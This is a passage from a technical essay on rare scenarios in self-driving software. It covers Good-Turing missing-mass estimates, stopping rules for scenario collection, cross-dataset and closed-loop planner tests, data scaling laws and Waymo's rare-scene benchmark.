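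A network can very easily tell a snowy street from a dry one. That pushes ½d close to 1, and the bound then cannot rule out the detector missing every pedestrian. The detector might still work well, because the snow that identifies the city may have little effect on how pedestrians look. *Transferability in Deep Learning* (2022), a survey, calls the bound loose because it takes the worst case over both detectors in the pair, although the developer knows which detector is going into the car. A later measure holds that detector fixed and gives a tighter bound.

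The bound also needs an allowance for the error in estimating d from a finite number of pictures. This allowance depends on the VC dimension, the largest number of pictures that detectors of this kind could label in every possible way. With a VC dimension of one million, which is modest for a network with millions of parameters, and a million pictures from each city, the allowance comes to more than 21. The bound is then uninformative, because an error rate cannot exceed 1. Developers also cannot measure λ without labelled pictures from the new city, so in practice they have to assume that it is small.

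A much tighter bound would still be little help in estimating rare harm, because it limits average error, which barely changes if the detector misses everyone on a sledge. For the same reason, *Exposing the Long-tail in Embodied Urban Navigation* (2026), which studies route planning learned from web videos, measures how rare a situation is separately from the planner's error in it. The divergence term doesn't help either, because estimating it requires images from the new conditions, and nobody can deliberately collect images of scenarios that nobody has thought of.

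### Types that appear only once

The Good-Turing estimate deals directly with what is absent. Alan Turing developed it while breaking Enigma codes in the Second World War, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. If a sample of n observations contains f₁ types that occur exactly once, then

chance that the next observation is of an unseen type ≈ f₁ / n

If the recorded scenes are sorted into types and one scene is removed, its type disappears from the data only if that scene was the sole example. So f₁/n is the share of recorded scenes whose type would have been new to the others, and it estimates roughly how likely the next scene on the road is to be of a new type. Lee and Böhme (2024) note in *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* that the formula is strictly right for a sample one observation smaller, which hardly matters when n is large.

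Suppose a supplier has 100,000 recorded scenes, and 40 scene types appear only once. The estimated chance that the next scene is of an unseen type, called the missing mass, is 40/100,000, or 0.04%. A fleet that meets a million scenes a day would meet about 400 of unseen types. The count of 40 could easily have been 30 or 50 by chance, which would change the daily figure to 300 or 500. The formula doesn't require the total number of types as an input, and it doesn't estimate that total.

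Better formulas improve modestly on the Good-Turing estimate. Lee and Böhme used a search algorithm to construct an estimator for each sample. These estimators had about 80% of the Good-Turing estimate's mean squared error, which makes the typical error about a tenth smaller.

Guaranteeing an estimate's accuracy is harder than computing the estimate. Without assumptions about how frequent the types are, the error of the Good-Turing estimate shrinks roughly as 1/√n. For 100,000 scenes that is about 0.3%, several times the estimate. Mossel and Ohannessian (2015), in *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass*, proved that no method is guaranteed to come within a given percentage of the true missing mass for every possible distribution. For example, if no type occurs exactly once in a sample, the Good-Turing estimate is zero, but the true missing mass might be one in a million or one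 in a billion. A long tail makes estimation easier because it keeps supplying types that occur once.

### What counts as a new type

The figure of 40 depends on how the supplier sorted its scenes. If it used only road type and weather, every type might occur thousands of times, and the missing mass would be zero. If it also recorded the colour of every coat and the position of every parked car, no two scenes would match, and the missing mass would be 100%. Someone who chose the categories after seeing the data could get any figure in between, so a supplier making a safety argument would need to fix them beforehand.

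Counting video frames instead of separate encounters also distorts the estimate. A camera that takes ten pictures a second will photograph a man on a sledge dozens of times as the car passes. He then no longer counts as a type seen only once, so f₁ can fall to zero even though the supplier has met only one sledge. The observations must also come from the roads where the car will drive, because an estimate of 0.04% for the first city cannot be applied to the second.

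Even a well-defined figure measures only novelty, and most novelty is harmless. One of the 400 daily scenes may contain a pink delivery van that the car handles like any other. The detector can also miss the woman in the pale coat even if the data include thousands of examples of her type, "pedestrian beside the road in winter".

*STADS* (2018), which treats software testing as a search for new species, shows that if random testing has exposed no error, the Good-Turing estimate gives an upper limit on the risk from undiscovered errors. The first error would count as a new species, so errors cannot be more frequent than new species. This limit is weak for driving. If the car had driven through all 100,000 scenes without a hazardous event, the estimate would put the limit at 0.04% of future scenes, whereas the zero-failure rule would put it at 0.003%. However, the Good-Turing estimate can give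 a warning before any failure has happened, using recordings that the supplier already has.

### When to stop collecting

In *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?*, Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019) based their rule for ending the search for new scenario types on the coupon collector's problem. The problem is to work out how many stickers a football fan has to buy, one at a time and at random, to complete the album.

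With 50 equally common types, the average number of scenes needed to see them all is 50 × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/50), or about 225. A 99% chance of seeing them all requires about 420. If one of the 50 occurs only once in 100,000 scenes, the average rises to about 100,000, and a 99% chance requires about 460,000. The other 49 types make almost no difference, because they will all have turned up long before the rare one does.

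Hauer and colleagues apply this to scene types that may be missing from the list. They sort the recorded scenes into known types, calculate how often each occurs, and add a hypothetical undiscovered type whose frequency the developer chooses. A simulation then repeatedly draws scenes at random to find how many are needed for a 99% probability of seeing every type. If the developer has recorded more scenes than that without finding a new type, collection can stop.

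One example in the paper has 45 known highway types and 50,000 recorded scenes. If an imaginary further type occurs once in 10,000 scenes, the simulation gives a requirement of 46,561 scenes, so the developer may stop collecting. If it occurs once in 100,000, the requirement is 512,982 and collection must continue. When a single rare type dominates, the method is again the zero-failure rule, with "no new type" in place of "no accident". At 99% confidence, the required number of scenes is 4.6 divided by the frequency of the imaginary type. The second figure therefore looks about 11% too high. It should be near 460,500, as it is for the paper's two city examples.

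The developer therefore has to choose the input that most affects the answer, and Hauer and colleagues concede that it is hard to choose well. The guarantee also covers each hidden type separately. A thousand types that each occur once in a million scenes all fall below a threshold of one in 10,000, yet together they make up one scene in a thousand. The Good-Turing estimate would reflect them, since about 48 of them would appear exactly once in 50,000 scenes. The simulation would reflect them too if someone had entered those 48 as separate types, because it would then have to run until each appeared again.

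Hauer and colleagues give "lane change", "cut-in" and "emergency braking" as examples of scenario types. With categories this broad, a kangaroo on the road would be counted as emergency braking rather than as a new type. Three of the four sets of frequencies in the experiments are invented. The fourth comes from real US driving data, but its makers sorted the recordings by hand into six types, so a seventh could not appear. The method also assumes that the scenes are independent and come from the right places, and the paper warns that more driving in flat country is unlikely to reveal scenarios specific to mountains.

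### When fixing failures barely helps

Stopping rules are based on the assumption that a long enough search will find nearly everything that matters. In *Software Risk and Autonomy*, a set of slides for a NASA workshop, Koopman (2018) gave an example where this assumption fails. Two cars each meet an unsafe "surprise" once every million miles. Their makers test them for a billion miles and fix whatever they find.

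| | Few types of surprise | Many types of surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Number of types | 100 | 100,000 |
| Miles between meetings with any one type | 100 million | 100 billion |
| Share of types met in a billion miles | Practically all | About 1% |
| Miles between surprises after the fixes | Very many, with luck | 1.01 million |

The second maker has repaired about a thousand defects and improved the car by 1%. Koopman concludes in his blog post *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* that a process of driving, failing and fixing may never reach acceptable safety if surprises follow a heavy-tailed distribution. Koopman and Wagner (2020) apply this argument to SOTIF in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*. They argue that finding enough unknown hazardous scenarios to be highly confident might cost more than any company can pay, even if the car handles every known hazard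 well.

Whether real surprises are distributed like this is an empirical question, and Koopman's slide of the heavy tail has a question mark in its title. Counting how often surprises repeat can settle it, but counting surprises during the first test miles cannot, because both cars start with the same rate. After 100 million miles, each maker would have logged about 100 surprises. Roughly 37 of the first car's surprises would be of a type met only once, compared with nearly all of the second's. By the Good-Turing formula, about 37% of the first car's next surprises would be of a new type, against almost 100% of the second's. This use of the formula counts only unsafe events, so it excludes harmless pink vans. It needs enough unsafe events to count, and somebody still has to decide when two of them are of the same type.

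The example also assumes that each repair fixes only one type of surprise. Retraining a network on a costume parade might also help it with other strangely dressed people. If each of the thousand repairs fixed ten types picked at random, the distance between surprises would still be only 1.1 million miles. If each fixed a hundred, it would be 2.7 million. The argument therefore depends largely on how far a repair carries over to cases nobody has encountered. Koopman accepts in his blog post that engineers can generalise from observed events to whole classes of unusual situation, and that this will help.

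Koopman has since become more doubtful about repairs. In the 2026 essay *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman points out that many rare cases are new combinations of ordinary things. For example, a person with a hand on a stop sign may be resting, or may be a road worker about to turn the sign round. Koopman adds that retraining sometimes fails to fix even a known problem, perhaps because it is hard to correct just one behaviour in a single network that does everything. Koopman expects companies to need at least another decade to catch enough rare cases, if they ever do, and sees the remote staff who help robotaxis with situations they can't handle as the industry's tacit admission of this. The forecast is one engineer's opinion, and the arithmetic in the table doesn't depend on it.

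In the blog post *Surprise Metrics (Metrics Episode 12)* (2020), Koopman proposes using the surprise rate to track progress. A surprise is an event that reveals something missing from the requirements or the description of the ODD. An ordinary programming error doesn't count, because the developers knew what they wanted and failed to build it. The surprise rate also differs from the number of times test drivers take over, because they do so for many reasons and someone has to sort out which cases were true surprises.

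The idea comes from software reliability growth modelling, in which engineers plot how many bugs they find each week and project the curve forward. Surprises that occur every hour during testing will probably continue at that rate after release, but hourly surprises are very unlikely if none has occurred in hundreds of thousands of hours. A rising rate can mean the software has become worse or the world has changed. In the car with 100,000 types, the rate would stay flat even as engineers made more repairs, which would reveal the ceiling.

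The surprise rate avoids the problem of defining types, but it depends on people looking for surprises. A team that ignores harmless odd behaviour will record few surprises, and its product will appear mature. The rate also measures only how often surprises occur, so it has to be combined with a measure of how well the car copes with them. Koopman wants evidence that the car usually notices when something is wrong and responds safely.

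### Why rare scenes teach a network so little

Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, argue that the rarity of dangerous events makes driving software harder to train as well as to test. At each training step, the software averages over a batch of examples to decide which way to shift its parameters. Nearly all driving scenes contain no information about how to avoid a crash. Their contributions to the shift cancel out on average, but each one adds noise.

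Liu and Feng compare this average with one that counts the contribution of every uninformative scene as zero. Over many samples, both averages point in the same direction. But if a share ρ of scenes is informative, the variance of the ordinary average is at least 1/ρ times as large. If one scene in a million is informative, the variance is at least a million times as large, and a developer would need about a million times as many examples for an equally reliable step.

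This factor assumes that uninformative scenes push the parameters about as hard as informative ones. Liu and Feng consider this realistic early in training, when the parameters are still random. *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) gives a reason why the noise might persist even after the network has mastered ordinary driving. Ordinary scenes often have several right answers, such as changing lane or staying behind a lorry, and the recording contains only the one that the driver chose. Each recording therefore pushes the network towards the driver's choice, even if the network has already learned that the alternatives are also acceptable.

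The calculation uses a small network in which 90% of the inputs are of a common kind with two equally good answers, and the rest are rare inputs with one answer each. Over T training steps, the useful signal about a rare input with probability p grows in proportion to pT, while the noise from the common inputs grows in proportion to √T. The signal exceeds the noise only when T is at least proportional to 1/p². An input that is ten times as rare therefore needs a hundred times as much training data, even though it takes only ten times as much data for the input to appear. When the errors on all the rare inputs are added up, halving the total takes 16 times as much data if the tail of rare inputs is moderately heavy, and about a thousand times as much if it is heavier.

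Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua write for Mobileye, a supplier of driving systems, and end their essay by pointing to the company's own way around the problem. Their model is also far simpler than a real driving network. But the mechanism is plausible. The noise is this bad only if ordinary scenes are as common in the training data as they are on the road, so training on a smaller share of them may reduce it.

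Training mainly on the informative scenes is also the first remedy that Liu and Feng discuss, and it is the idea behind dense reinforcement learning in simulation. Somebody must first record those scenes and recognise them. Crashes alone are not enough, since training also requires near misses in which a driver did the right thing. Automated cars cannot collect enough of either until they are safe enough to deploy in large numbers, and they may not become safe enough without the data. Liu and Feng call this the "dilemma zone". Developers can instead collect data from cars that people drive, as Tesla does by running its software in the background and picking out events of interest. Roadside sensors could also make dangerous situations rarer, and future methods might infer rare cases from ordinary ones, as people seem to do.

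Rarity also limits simulated traffic. If a model of human drivers gets the probability of some manoeuvre wrong by one in 10,000, the error would matter in few applications, but it is a hundred times the probability of a dangerous event that occurs once in a million. *Collision Snapshot Guided Time-Reversed Safety-Critical Scenario Generation* (2026) still presents the curse of rarity as a major obstacle to full autonomy. To address it, the paper starts from a collision and works backwards in time to the traffic that led to it.

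### Types with too few examples

The missing mass counts only types that are absent from the data, so it understates the problem if a network needs many examples of each type. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, propose a measure that also counts thinly covered types. The blind-spot mass B(τ) is the total probability of all types with fewer than τ examples in the data. At τ = 1 it equals the missing mass. Overall accuracy is then a weighted average, like the pedestrian detector's overall miss rate. With B at 10%, an accuracy of 99% on covered types and 70% on the rest gives 96.1% overall. Pal and colleagues call this a ceiling on accuracy, but the average sets no ceiling by itself, because a network may do well on types it has rarely seen, and its accuracy on those types has to be measured.

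They tried the measure on data from wearable motion sensors and on hospital records. One sensor set held 1,674 short recordings of 12 activities. A second, public set held 1,533 recordings of 14 activities by two people. Adding the tilt of the sensor to the definition of a type raised the number of types in the public set from 14 to 44, and adding the intensity of movement raised it to 78. The blind-spot mass also rose, although the data had not changed. They sorted the 275 admissions in the hospital set by diagnosis code. At τ = 5, the blind-spot mass was 94.9% for the hospital data and also for the first sensor set under a very fine definition of types.

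Pal and colleagues take this agreement as evidence of a general property of machine learning, but the evidence is weak because the result depends so heavily on the categories. In the hospital data, 94.9% means that only 14 of 275 admissions had a code that occurred at least five times, which is unsurprising for a small sample and a long list of diagnoses. A coarser list would have given a lower figure. The frequencies also probably don't reflect real use. Forward and backward falls make up almost 15% of the recordings in the first sensor set, a far larger share than they take up in daily life.

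The paper's calculation also contains an error. Although the paper cites Good and Turing, its results use each type's share of the sample as its probability. A type that never occurred gets a probability of zero, so the method would always report a missing mass of zero. This is easy to fix with the Good-Turing estimate of B(τ), which is the share of observations whose type occurs τ times or fewer. The paper counts only those whose type occurs fewer than τ times. Suppose that in the supplier's 100,000 scenes 40 types occur once, 25 twice, 18 three times, 14 four times and 11 five times. These types account for 255 scenes, so B(5) is about 0.26%, and the fleet would meet about 2,550 thinly covered scenes a day. The paper's method would leave out the 11 types that occur five times and give 0.20%.

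The paper contains no driving data, and applying its measure to driving would require several things the supplier in this example doesn't have. One is a definition of types that relates to the detector's errors. *The Blind Spot of Adaptation* (2026) does something similar by breaking driving scenes into elements and scoring each by its rarity. But its 180,000 scenes come from 15 separate sources, so their frequencies may not match those on any real road. Representative frequencies would have to come from customers' cars, as in the project of Reichenbächer and colleagues. Pal and colleagues also define a version of the measure that weights each type by the harm it could cause, and someone would have to justify those weights for driving.

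The other gap is the threshold τ, because five examples may be plenty for a new colour of van but far too few for a child on a sledge. To set τ for driving, a developer would have to add examples of a type gradually and measure how quickly the detector's miss rate for that type falls.

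## Experiments on driving datasets: new places, bad weather, rare objects and more data

Researchers can measure how much a gap in the training data reduces a network's performance by training it on one set of recordings and testing it on another. They need labels for both sets, so they can only test conditions they already know about and have recorded.

### Cars in Germany and America

In *Train in Germany, Test in The USA* (2020), Wang, Chen and colleagues trained a 3D object detector on each of five driving datasets in turn and tested it on the others. The detector was a network that placed a box around each car in space instead of in an image. It used data from lidar, a laser scanner that measures the distance to surrounding surfaces. The oldest dataset, KITTI, came from the area around Karlsruhe in Germany, by day and in clear weather. Waymo, the American robotaxi company, recorded another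 in Phoenix, San Francisco and Mountain View, including at night and in rain.

The measure was average precision, which runs from 0 to 100% and is high when a detector finds most cars with few false alarms. A detection counted only if the predicted and true boxes shared at least 70% of the total space they covered. On Waymo's easiest cases, unobstructed cars within 30 metres, the detector trained on Waymo's data scored 85.3%, while the one trained on KITTI scored 11.9%.

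In tests on KITTI, detectors trained elsewhere mostly still found the cars but misjudged their size. When Wang and colleagues accepted looser boxes, these detectors did about as well as the one trained on KITTI. Germany's best-selling car was a Volkswagen about four metres long, while America's best-selling vehicle was a Ford pickup of about five metres. A laser scanner reaches only the near sides of a car, so the network has to infer the rest from the cars in its training data.

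Wang and colleagues then corrected the dimensions of the box around each car the KITTI detector had found, without changing the box's position or angle. The score on Waymo's easy cases rose to 77.1%, so car size explained 65 of the 73 points lost. A developer would not know the size of every car in advance, but using the average recovers much of the lost score. Rescaling the German cars to the American average and training further gave 53.3%, and training further on ten labelled American scenes gave 70.9%.

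This result is reassuring because most of the loss had one cause, which was easy to correct. Before the test, though, an engineer might reasonably have blamed the weather, the light or the different laser scanners. The result covers only cars, and correcting for length is unlikely to help much with pedestrians.

The lack of rain and darkness in KITTI's training data reduced performance surprisingly little here. With the right dimensions, the detector trained on KITTI came within about eight points of the one trained on Waymo's data. Unlike a camera, a laser scanner supplies its own light, so this result is compatible with the night-time misses that George and colleagues measured on camera images. Fog and falling snow scatter laser light and degrade the measurement, so testing in a different city does not replace testing in those conditions.

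### Predicting where others will go

A motion predictor estimates the paths of other road users over the next few seconds. Yao, Goehring and Reichardt (2025), in *Beyond In-Distribution Performance*, trained three predictors on Argoverse 2, an American dataset, and tested them on Waymo's, then did the reverse. They concluded that the 200,000 Argoverse scenarios produced more robust predictors than the 472,000 from Waymo, the opposite of what they had expected. Their own predictor's error hardly changed when it was trained on Argoverse and tested on Waymo, but grew by 78% when the datasets were swapped.

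A predictor may score worse on a new dataset than on the one it was trained on because the new data is unfamiliar or because the dataset is harder. The table therefore arranges the predictor's results by test set and gives the average distance between predicted and actual positions over 4.1 seconds.

| | Tested on Argoverse 2 | Tested on Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on Argoverse 2 | 1.16 m | 1.14 m |
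| Trained on Waymo | 1.46 m | 0.82 m |

Waymo's scenarios look easier, since even the predictor trained on Argoverse did slightly better on them. Training on Waymo instead of Argoverse raised the error on Argoverse's test set by 26%, while training on Argoverse instead of Waymo raised the error on Waymo's test set by 39%. By this measure Waymo, the larger dataset, transferred a little better, but having more than twice as many scenarios did not remove the loss. Yao and colleagues suspect that noise levels differ between the datasets, and that their conversion to a common format made Waymo's prediction task too easy to prepare a model for Argoverse.

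A predictor's score on familiar roads is also a poor guide to how well it will do on unfamiliar ones. *STEP* (2025) took predictors trained on Argoverse 2 and tested them on rounD, a dataset of German roundabouts. Two that scored about equally well on Argoverse 2 scored very differently on rounD when their training included some roundabout data. Without any such data, all of them did much worse than predictors trained on rounD. As with the ten American scenes, adding a small amount of local data made up most of the difference.

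### Planners on familiar streets

An end-to-end planner computes the car's path directly from sensor data. The usual benchmark is NAVSIM, which uses recorded drives from Boston, Pittsburgh, Las Vegas and Singapore. The planner receives one moment of a recording and plans the next four seconds. A simple simulation then moves the car along that plan while the surrounding traffic repeats its recorded movements. The score, out of 100, combines progress, comfort and the time left before a possible collision. A plan is penalized for causing a collision and scores zero if it leaves the road.

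Poh, Rösch and Stiller (2026), in *Don't Test Where You Trained*, found that 89.6% of NAVSIM's test scenes lie within four metres of a training scene. They divided the cities into separate districts for training and testing, then trained each planner once on NAVSIM's original split and once on their own. They tested both versions on the same 7,941 scenes, which neither had trained on. The version from the original split had usually trained on another drive down the same street, while the version from the district split had not.

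| Planner | Score, original training | Score, separate districts | Scenes scoring zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 87.5 | 81.4 | 5.4% → 10.6% |
| Latent TransFuser | 81.0 | 77.2 | 12.1% → 15.1% |
| DrivoR | 93.2 | 89.7 | 2.7% → 5.5% |
| Ego-MLP (no sensors) | 64.3 | 62.8 | 28.4% → 30.1% |

Complete failures about doubled for two of the planners, even though the loss was only three to six points. The sensorless planner cannot recognise a place, so its smaller loss roughly indicates how much comes from the changed mix of training data. For DiffusionDrive, the two versions differed by 6.9 points where an original training drive had passed within five metres, and by only 0.7 elsewhere. The original version also drew stretches of road that no camera could see, because it had memorised the streets.

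Moving to another city has a larger effect. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) trained a planner called SparseDrive on the Boston part of nuScenes, another public dataset, and tested it in three districts of Singapore, where traffic keeps left. The share of plans that led to a collision rose from 0.01% in Boston to between 0.10% and 0.51%. The average distance from the human driver's path rose from 0.61 metres to between 1.06 and 1.32 metres. The Boston results are probably better than they would be on unfamiliar streets, since the standard nuScenes split also uses some of the same streets for training and testing. Letting the planner adjust itself during the test lowered the Singapore collision rates to between 0.06% and 0.47%.

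Training on data from the new city also helps. In *RoCA* (2025), it cut a SparseDrive model's collision rate on turns in Singapore from 0.281% to 0.199%. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) used a reward for good driving instead of recordings of local drivers, and improved planners that had moved from Singapore to Boston and Pittsburgh. Training on other cities instead is less dependable. *To Route or to Adapt?* (2026) adapted a planner to three cities at a time and tested it in the fourth. The benefit carried over almost fully among the American cities but only partly to Singapore. Left-hand traffic is an obvious possible cause, though Singapore and Las Vegas differ in many other ways.

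### How little of the scene a planner needs

In *Driving on Memory*, Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026) replaced the camera images used by the planner DrivoR with stored data from earlier drives past the same spot. The planner then had information about the street but none about the current traffic. It scored 91.1 on NAVSIM, compared with 93.7 with cameras and 72.9 with neither cameras nor stored data.

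A planner can score above 90 while ignoring every other road user, mostly because of two features of the test. First, the planner receives the car's speed and acceleration, so if the human driver was already braking for a red light, it can continue to brake. Second, the test lasts only four seconds, which leaves little time for a collision, especially if the planner drives cautiously where traffic is usually dense.

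Löwens and colleagues doubt that planners overfit to places. Removing Pittsburgh from the training data did not lower DrivoR's score on a harder version of NAVSIM, which includes artificial views from positions the recording car never occupied. Poh and colleagues also removed Pittsburgh, but tested two other planners on ordinary recordings. Both planners lost about 11 points in Pittsburgh and less than one point elsewhere. Both findings can hold because the planners and scenes differ. It is still unknown whether memorised streets also help in the artificial views.

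*DriveZero* (2026) reports a planner with a record score of 95.3 on the original NAVSIM test, above the 94.8 of the human drivers in the recordings. The planner scored higher on progress, 92.5 against 87.5, but it caused a few collisions and occasionally left the road, which the humans never did.

### Replayed recordings and driving that reacts

An open-loop test replays a recorded human drive, so the planner's decisions do not affect what it receives next. Suppose a planner steers ten centimetres too far left every second. In the replay, each new image comes from the human driver's position in the middle of the lane, so the error never exceeds ten centimetres. On a real road, each image comes from wherever the car is. After ten seconds, the car is a metre too far left, and its view of the road is rare in the training data because human drivers seldom drift that far. A closed-loop test reproduces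 this drift by moving the simulated car and generating each view from its new position.

*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compared published results on NAVSIM with results on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark in a simulator. Eight planners had complete results on both, and their rankings agreed well, with a correlation of 0.90 (1 is perfect agreement), although some changed places. But the part of the NAVSIM score that measures collisions had a correlation of only 0.45 with closed-loop performance, compared with 0.83 for the part that measures progress.

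With only eight planners, the true correlation for the total score could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 to almost 1, and the one for collisions could be zero. Good planners also score between about 97 and 99 on the collision part, so it barely distinguishes them. The study therefore gives a developer no grounds for relying on collision results, though it doesn't show that they are useless. *DriveE2E* (2025), which tests five planners in simulations rebuilt from real traffic, reports a reversal in ranking. VAD stayed closest to the recorded paths, but UniAD did best when the planners had to drive, and even UniAD completed only 47% of its runs.

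The planner that drove from memory lost far more performance on Bench2Drive and a second closed-loop benchmark than on NAVSIM, as one would hope from tests in which other traffic matters. A weakness of closed-loop tests is that their roads and road users are artificial.

### What more data buys

If a network's error on new places and situations fell quickly with more data, a carmaker could record its way out of the problem. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, trained a planner on between 10,000 and 4 million recorded demonstrations, the largest set amounting to about 30,000 hours. The average distance from the human driver's path followed a power law:

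error ∝ (number of demonstrations)^(−0.188)

Doubling the data cuts the error by 12%, and halving the error takes 40 times as much data.

Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, found a less favourable curve at the chip company NVIDIA. They used between 16 and 8,192 hours of driving from more than ten countries, and kept the training and test regions apart. Their measure was the distance between the planned and the actual position after three seconds. With the error at 16 hours set to about 1, the fit was

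error = 0.543 + 1.358 × hours^(−0.396)

The first term is a floor on this network's error that more data cannot lower. At 8,192 hours the error was down to 0.58, so little was left to gain. Another 1% improvement would take about 4,000 more hours, and 5% would take 273,000. These estimates may be optimistic, because a curve fitted to the smaller datasets predicted that 4,793 hours would reach the accuracy that actually took 8,192. A larger network reached that accuracy with about 3,000 hours, so part of the floor was due to the smaller network rather than the data.

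Waymo had far more data. Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, used 447,000 hours of human driving to train 84 models that predict the movements of several road users together. The prediction loss L, a measure of how improbable the model found what actually happened, fell with the amount of computation C used in training as

L = aCᵇ + L∞

where b is negative and L∞ is again a floor. The best use of extra computation was to increase the model's parameters in proportion to C^0.63 and the number of training examples in proportion to C^0.44. Ten times the computation therefore calls for 4.3 times the parameters and 2.8 times the examples. At the same computing budget, the best driving model was about 50 times smaller than the best language model. Baniodeh and colleagues suggest that driving needs more data relative to model size because less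 common behaviour is so thinly represented.

The studies disagree about whether more data and computation keep improving actual driving. In Waymo's simulator, failures kept falling as computation grew. A failure meant causing a collision, or making much more or much less progress than the human driver had. In NVIDIA's simulator, the average distance before the car left the road levelled off at around one kilometre after 256 hours of training data. Zheng and colleagues found that safety scores rose quickly at first, then more slowly from somewhere between 200,000 and 700,000 demonstrations.

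This may be partly because Waymo's models receive a list of road users, lanes and traffic lights, while NVIDIA's receives camera images, which look different in a simulator. NVIDIA's test also used just two highway scenarios. Waymo's better result is limited as evidence for a SOTIF argument, because a pedestrian the perception software misses never appears on the list.

### Do rare cases improve as fast?

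The NVIDIA study is the most informative here because it fits a separate curve for each of three manoeuvres. The error reductions in this table come from those curves.

| Manoeuvre | Share of the data | Fall in error from 16 to 8,192 hours | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane keeping | 91.8% | 42% | 0.88 m |
| Turning | 5.2% | 41% | 1.73 m |
| Changing lane | 3.0% | 30% | 1.54 m |

Lane changes, the rarest of the three manoeuvres, improved most slowly. Of the two manoeuvres whose fitted curves included a floor, lane changes had the higher one. But turns are nearly as rare and improved about as fast as lane keeping, so rarity alone does not determine how fast a manoeuvre improves. The larger network also helped lane changes most, matching the smaller network's accuracy on them with 78% less data, compared with 64% less for lane keeping.

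But a manoeuvre that makes up 3% of driving is hardly in the long tail. About 5% of the NVIDIA recordings came from roads with snow or ice, which is about 400 hours in the largest dataset, but these curves do not separate them from the rest. Waymo's curves separate cars, pedestrians and cyclists, but not rare situations from common ones. The curves therefore cannot be used to estimate how many hours of data it would take to halve the error for rare cases such as people on sledges.

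Choosing which data to add works better than simply collecting more. Zheng and colleagues added examples of two kinds of scenario that their planner handled badly, both involving moves between main and side roads, while keeping the total size of the dataset constant. Increasing the first kind from 4,972 to 21,836 examples cut the average error from 0.79 to 0.53 metres. Increasing the second from 643 to 2,569 cut it from 0.79 to 0.59 metres. Under the study's power law, quadrupling the entire dataset would cut the average error by 23%, so a few thousand well-chosen recordings helped with these scenarios about as much as millions of ordinary ones might have. This fits Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's argument that ordinary scenes outweigh rare ones in training.

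Zheng and colleagues left two kinds of situation entirely out of a planner's training data: steering around an obstacle on a highway and waiting in a queue to turn. With 50,000 demonstrations, the planner did worse on both than on similar situations it had trained on. With 2 million, the gap narrowed sharply, and the planner did better on the highway obstacles than on the comparison scenes. It had learned separately to drive fast and to steer around obstacles at low speed, and it combined the two.

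This is the best evidence here against a purely pessimistic view of the long tail because, as Koopman notes, many rare cases are new combinations of familiar things. However, the test was open-loop. The training data also included every element being combined, so the test does not show what the planner would do with an object unlike any it had trained on.

### Waymo's collection of rare scenes

Most public datasets contain too few strange events to be useful for testing how systems handle them. In *WOD-E2E*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) therefore searched Waymo's recordings for such events. In a trial on 6.4 million miles, automatic filters picked out 6,888 miles, and people then rejected 70% of that, leaving about one mile in 3,000. The published dataset has 4,021 clips of 20 seconds each, with animals and furniture on the road, cyclists losing control, people directing traffic at roadworks,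 flooded streets and some snow.

The filters rely largely on labels that Waymo's software attached to the recordings. They can therefore miss objects that the software did not recognise, although a separate search uses Google's Gemini model to look for unusual objects directly. The same categories of scene also appear throughout the dataset, so a good result does not show that a planner can handle a kind of object it never trained on.

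Swerving and stopping may both be reasonable in such scenes, so distance from the human driver's path is a poor measure. Xu and colleagues instead had people score three possible five-second paths for each scene, giving each path a score out of 10. A planner whose path stays close to a rated path gets that path's score. At normal speeds, "close" means within one metre sideways and four metres lengthwise after three seconds, and the limits are wider after five seconds. Beyond those limits the score falls steeply, but never below 4.

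It is hard to judge from the raters' scores how safe a planner is. Raters start from 10 and deduct two points for a safety violation, so a path with one violation can still score 8. Because scores can't fall below 4, the average can also hide failures. A planner that scored 4 in one scene out of ten and 8.6 in the rest would average 8.14, the same as the best published system.

### Does broad pretraining supply the missing experience?

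That system is a vision-language-action (VLA) model. Developers start with a general model trained on large amounts of text and images, then train it to output a driving path, often preceded by a written explanation. The general training data includes many examples of sledges and costume parades, and developers hope this makes up for their absence from driving recordings.

Published scores on Waymo's hidden test scenes give this only partial support. They come from Xu and colleagues, from *DriveMA* (2026) and from Seo and Joa (2026), in *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?*

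| System | Built on a language model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Swin-Trajectory | No | 7.54 |
| AutoVLA | Yes | 7.56 |
| DiffusionLTF | No | 7.72 |
| HMVLM | Yes | 7.74 |
| UniPlan | No | 7.78 |
| Poutine | Yes | 7.99 |
| RAP | No | 8.04 |
| DriveMA (larger version) | Yes | 8.08 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 with adjusted reasoning | Yes | 8.14 |

The two best systems use language models, but RAP scores within a tenth of a point of the top system without one. AutoVLA, HMVLM and Poutine start from the same family of language models, yet their scores span 0.43 points, so what the developers did after pretraining evidently matters a great deal. Poutine, for instance, used the raters' score itself as a training reward. The small Swin-Trajectory network slightly outscored Waymo's own baseline, a Gemini model further trained on this dataset and no other driving data.

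The better evidence for pretraining comes from the hardest scenes, which people selected by hand. On these scenes, the smaller version of DriveMA scored 7.25 and UniPlan scored 6.65. That lead of 0.60 is about twice DriveMA's lead on the whole test, as we would expect if general knowledge helped most with the strangest events. But the two systems also differ in many other ways. A fair test would compare the same network, trained with and without the general material, on rare scenes, and none of these comparisons does that.

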